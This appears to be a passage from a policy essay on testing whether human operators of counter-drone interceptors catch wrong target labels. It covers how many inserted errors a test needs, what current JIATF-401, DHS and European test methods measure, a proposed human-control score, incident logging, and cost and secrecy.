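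Each false track needs some evidence against its label, such as a camera picture or an approved flight plan. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can detect them, and whether the available interventions work. Testers can check these separately by giving experienced examiners the same screen and unlimited time. If the examiners can't find the error either, the screen lacks the evidence. If they can but the crew can't, the crew needs more time or training. If the crew notices the error but the drone attacks anyway, the fault is in the cancel function or the link.

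The test should record:

- Errors caught, counted separately for helicopters, friendly drones and so on.
- Correct attacks wrongly refused. Buser and colleagues had no usable figure for the equivalent, false alarms on harmless bags, because the machines stored only totals that included bags rejected for liquids or laptops.
- Time per decision. Doroftei and colleagues propose timing how long operators take to acknowledge an alert, get a camera onto the object and verify what it is. These times would expose a clumsy console, but an operator who approved everything instantly would get excellent ones.
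- Information consulted, meaning which views the operator opened before answering, and for how long.
- Cancellations that arrived in time. Testers would reveal some errors only after launch and check whether the order reached the drone while it could still turn away. This takes live flights, some of them under jamming, with the interceptor programmed to pass well to one side of its target.

Refusing an attack can also be easier in an exercise than in service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says real oversight requires, among other conditions, that overriding the machine does not harm the overseer's career in an organisation that measures throughput. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar requirement, that overseers have "fitting intentions" as well as knowledge and power. An operator who recognises that the target is a helicopter but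 approves the attack because the unit ranks people by interceptions lacks those intentions. The exercise will reveal this only if the unit's usual rankings apply during it.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose an operator faces 300 inserted errors and wrongly approves none of them. The true rate of wrongful approval could still be about 1 percent, because someone with that rate would get through 300 independent trials without a mistake about 5 percent of the time. The highest rate p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence after n trials without a mistake comes from:

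(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 ÷ n

If errors are as rare in the test as in service, the operator spends most of the time on correct labels. The table is based on the assumptions that one label in 100 is wrong and that each decision takes 15 seconds.

| Inserted errors, all caught | Highest plausible rate of wrongful approval | Decisions needed | Time without breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 | 4 hours |
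| 30 | 10% | 3,000 | 12.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 | 125 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 1,250 hours |

In the illustrative mass raid, where two of 893 flagged tracks were harmless, 300 errors would take about 134,000 decisions, or 560 hours.

Making errors more common shortens the test but changes how operators behave. If one label in five is wrong, 300 errors take only about six hours, but operators would soon expect errors and start looking for them. A crew that did well in this test might therefore do much worse at a post where one label in 500 is wrong.

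Airports partly avoid the problem by testing screeners continuously. The machines in Buser and colleagues' study showed a fake threat in 2.9 percent of bags during ordinary work, so screeners saw threats about as often at work as in the test. Interceptor crews could do something similar in drills. If 20 operators each judged 100 tracks a week and 1 percent of the tracks had wrong labels, the unit would collect 300 error trials in 15 weeks. Inserting errors during real operations would be more realistic but riskier. The software would have to block the launch whenever an operator approved a fake, and an operator might mistake a real Shahed for a test.

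Pooling a unit's results can overstate the evidence, because the calculation assumes independent trials and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With 30 operators, ten trials each and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the 300 trials give only as much information as about 158 independent ones (300 ÷ 1.9), and the highest plausible rate of missed errors rises to 1.9 percent. An average can also hide a bad operator. If 29 people catch every error and one approves half of them, the unit's rate is still below 2 percent.

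Comparing individuals fairly takes more trials than most units would expect. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variance in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was luck. A standard formula predicts the effect of making a test k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

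Doubling the length of the test would raise its reliability from 0.7 to 0.82. For decisions that affect somebody's job, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Meeting that standard took an average of 481 fakes per screener in half a year. By the last half-year it would have taken 728, more than any screener saw, because most screeners were catching nearly all the fakes and their scores were too similar to distinguish them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy fakes when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent.

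Choosing between two consoles takes much less testing. If crews catch 90 percent of errors with one and 60 percent with the other, about 32 independent error trials on each would detect the difference four times out of five. If one decision in 100 involves an error, each console would need about 3,200 decisions, or some 13 hours of testing, which several operators could share.

### What current tests measure

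On 10 March 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, released standard guidelines for testing counter-drone technologies. The guidelines set baseline criteria for repeatable tests, so that the services could share data and stop duplicating each other's work, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws*. At first only a summary was public. The task force later published the full unclassified version, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria*.

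The announcements present the guidelines as a way to evaluate equipment, and none mentions counting how many wrong labels a crew catches. The first exercise to apply the guidelines combined instrument data on the systems with "operator feedback", according to the U.S. Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*. Operators can report a confusing screen, but they can't report a mistake they didn't notice, such as approving a helicopter as a target. The task force's evaluation of a system called SkyValor in Arizona also focused on equipment. UAS Magazine's *JIATF-401 validates next-generation counter-drone technology at Yuma* reports the result as the system's ability to detect, track, identify and defeat small drones.

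In a similar test for police in September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security spent a week trying out counter-drone products with local officers. *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech With State and Local Law Enforcement* (2026) describes the officers evaluating the products but doesn't describe any evaluation of the officers' decisions. The department publishes its test methods and results for emergency services, so it would be well suited to run a test with inserted errors. Singsit (2026) reported in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* that five federal departments agreed in November on a process for evaluating counter-drone technologies before deployment, and a test with inserted errors would also fit into that process.

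Europe's COURAGEOUS test method was published as a CEN agreement, *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), with ten standard scenarios ranging from prisons to sea borders. Its performance metrics cover detection, tracking and identification equipment. The Government of Canada's *Counter Uncrewed Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2027 (Urban) Test Plan Template* comes slightly closer to testing people. Its example objectives include operator workload and situational awareness, but companies choose their own objectives, so a company with a poor console can leave these out.

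The FBI certificate that American police need and the operator certificate that the Pentagon's directive requires mostly show that an operator has been trained. Neither requirement, as published, includes a minimum catch rate. The European Union is stricter with airport security screeners, requiring extra training for those whose detection of fake threats falls below a threshold.

### Can anyone certify human control?

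*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical score for human control. The score is meant for cyber weapons that choose their own targets, but its five parts would suit an interceptor. Each part gets a score from 0 to 1, and the total is the weighted average of the five.

| Part | What earns full marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Someone has documented the system's behaviour across all the conditions of its use | 0.25 |
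| Prediction | The people who deploy it can list its possible targets in advance | 0.25 |
| Override | A designated operator can abort at any moment | 0.30 |
| Time | Hours or more between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible | 0.10 |
| Audit | Someone outside the unit can review a log of every action | 0.10 |

The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 for the mixed targets in the main example and 0.98 for wholly civilian ones.

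A system can pass on its weighted average even if it scores zero on one part. With zero on time and full marks on everything else, it scores 0.90, above the pass mark of 0.875. An interceptor whose cancel button always works, but whose operator has half a second to press it, could get almost exactly that score. A zero on override lowers the total to 0.70, which fails, but Nayak and colleagues point out that a weak override score of 0.60, with full marks elsewhere, gives 0.88 and passes. They therefore want a separate check of each part as well as the total.

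Separate minimums are the right remedy, but the scheme would need a different scale for time. The current one gives full marks only for times measured in hours, so every interceptor scores close to zero, whether its design is good or bad. A better measure would be the share of inserted errors for which a cancellation reached the drone in time.

Nayak and colleagues say their weights are illustrative, and so is the pass mark. They scored eleven real cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, and only an imaginary, well-governed defensive system passed, with 0.91. When they had a language model apply the same criteria in three separate runs, it gave the imaginary system 0.80 to 0.82, which is a fail. The scores are also based on documents, so an operator who has never refused anything earns full marks for override as long as the abort function exists.

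People disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires, so a certificate of it would also be open to dispute. A narrower certificate would be easier to defend. It could state that, with up to four targets a minute, a specific crew using a specific console and software version caught 280 of 300 errors inserted at a frequency of one in 100, and wrongly refused 2 percent of correct attacks. A buyer who expects ten targets a minute would know that the certificate doesn't cover that rate.

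### What to record in case something goes wrong

After a wrong attack, such as an interceptor under a veto arrangement hitting a helicopter, investigators need to know what the operator saw, when they saw it, and what the system would have done without them.

| Time | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Labels track 17 "Shahed" and schedules a launch for 02:10:35 unless stopped | Reviewing track 12 |
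| 02:10:27 | Displays the map and label for track 17 | Opens track 17 |
| 02:10:31 | Displays the first camera picture | Looks at the picture |
| 02:10:35 | Launches the interceptor | Still looking |
| 02:10:41 | Sends the cancel order, but the drone doesn't acknowledge it | Presses Cancel |
| 02:11:20 | Loses the interceptor's signal on impact | Still pressing Cancel |

A reviewer who saw only a log of launches and cancellations might conclude that the operator reacted six seconds too late. The full record suggests that the problems were a camera picture that arrived only four seconds before the launch and a link that failed with 39 seconds left to turn the drone away.

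Doroftei and colleagues recommend recording the sensor feeds at full resolution, along with a synchronised timeline of the system's and operator's actions, so that investigators can replay an incident. They also recommend logging the reason whenever an operator dismisses an alert. CEN includes a standard log format for detection equipment, which would cover the system's half of the table. The operator's half requires a recording of the screen. Investigators could have used such a recording to answer a question that the Vincennes tapes left open.

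The scheduled launch time is the log entry most easily forgotten. If the system launches unless an operator vetoes it, investigators can use this time to work out what would have happened without the operator. If the system launches only after an operator confirms, it would have done nothing without the operator, so the log should store the software's recommendation instead. Investigators can also rerun the recorded data to see whether the software repeats the mistake, provided somebody has kept the exact version and its settings. A unit could use the same records from ordinary nights to count how often its operators changed an outcome and how often the change was an improvement.

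### Cost, secrecy and war

The test requires 125 hours of decisions, which is a lot for a small unit, but most of it needs only a console and recordings, and the crews have to train anyway. The live cancellation trials are the most expensive part. Even if 30 trials each destroyed a $5,000 interceptor, the losses would total $150,000, about 3 percent of the price of one Patriot missile. Smaller police forces could share a test centre, though they would still have to release officers for the test.

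Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. An enemy who knew which objects crews tend to refuse could make attack drones resemble them. Governments already restrict some documents in this field. The Department of Energy's *Management of Unmanned Aircraft System Operations and Countermeasures* (2022), a standard for security exercises involving drones, is not available on the department's standards website. But the method, the number of trials and the tester's name reveal little to an attacker. The catch rates for each type of object could go to inspectors and legislators with clearance. JIATF-401 published its guidelines after first releasing only a summary, so officials can safely publish at least some of what they initially withhold.

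Commanders already under Shahed attack have a good case against waiting 15 weeks for the test when nearly everything in the sky is hostile and no friendly aircraft are flying, because a delay would lead to more deaths and the errors that the test looks for are rare. They could still run a short test first, inserting 30 errors on one console over two or three days. A crew that approves ten of them needs help before certification. The rest of the evidence could come from combat. If a force launched 5,000 interceptors a month and 1 percent went after the wrong object, the interceptors' video would show 50 real errors. The video would not cover objects that operators refused to attack, so the force would have to send a camera drone after some of those objects to check whether the refusals were right.
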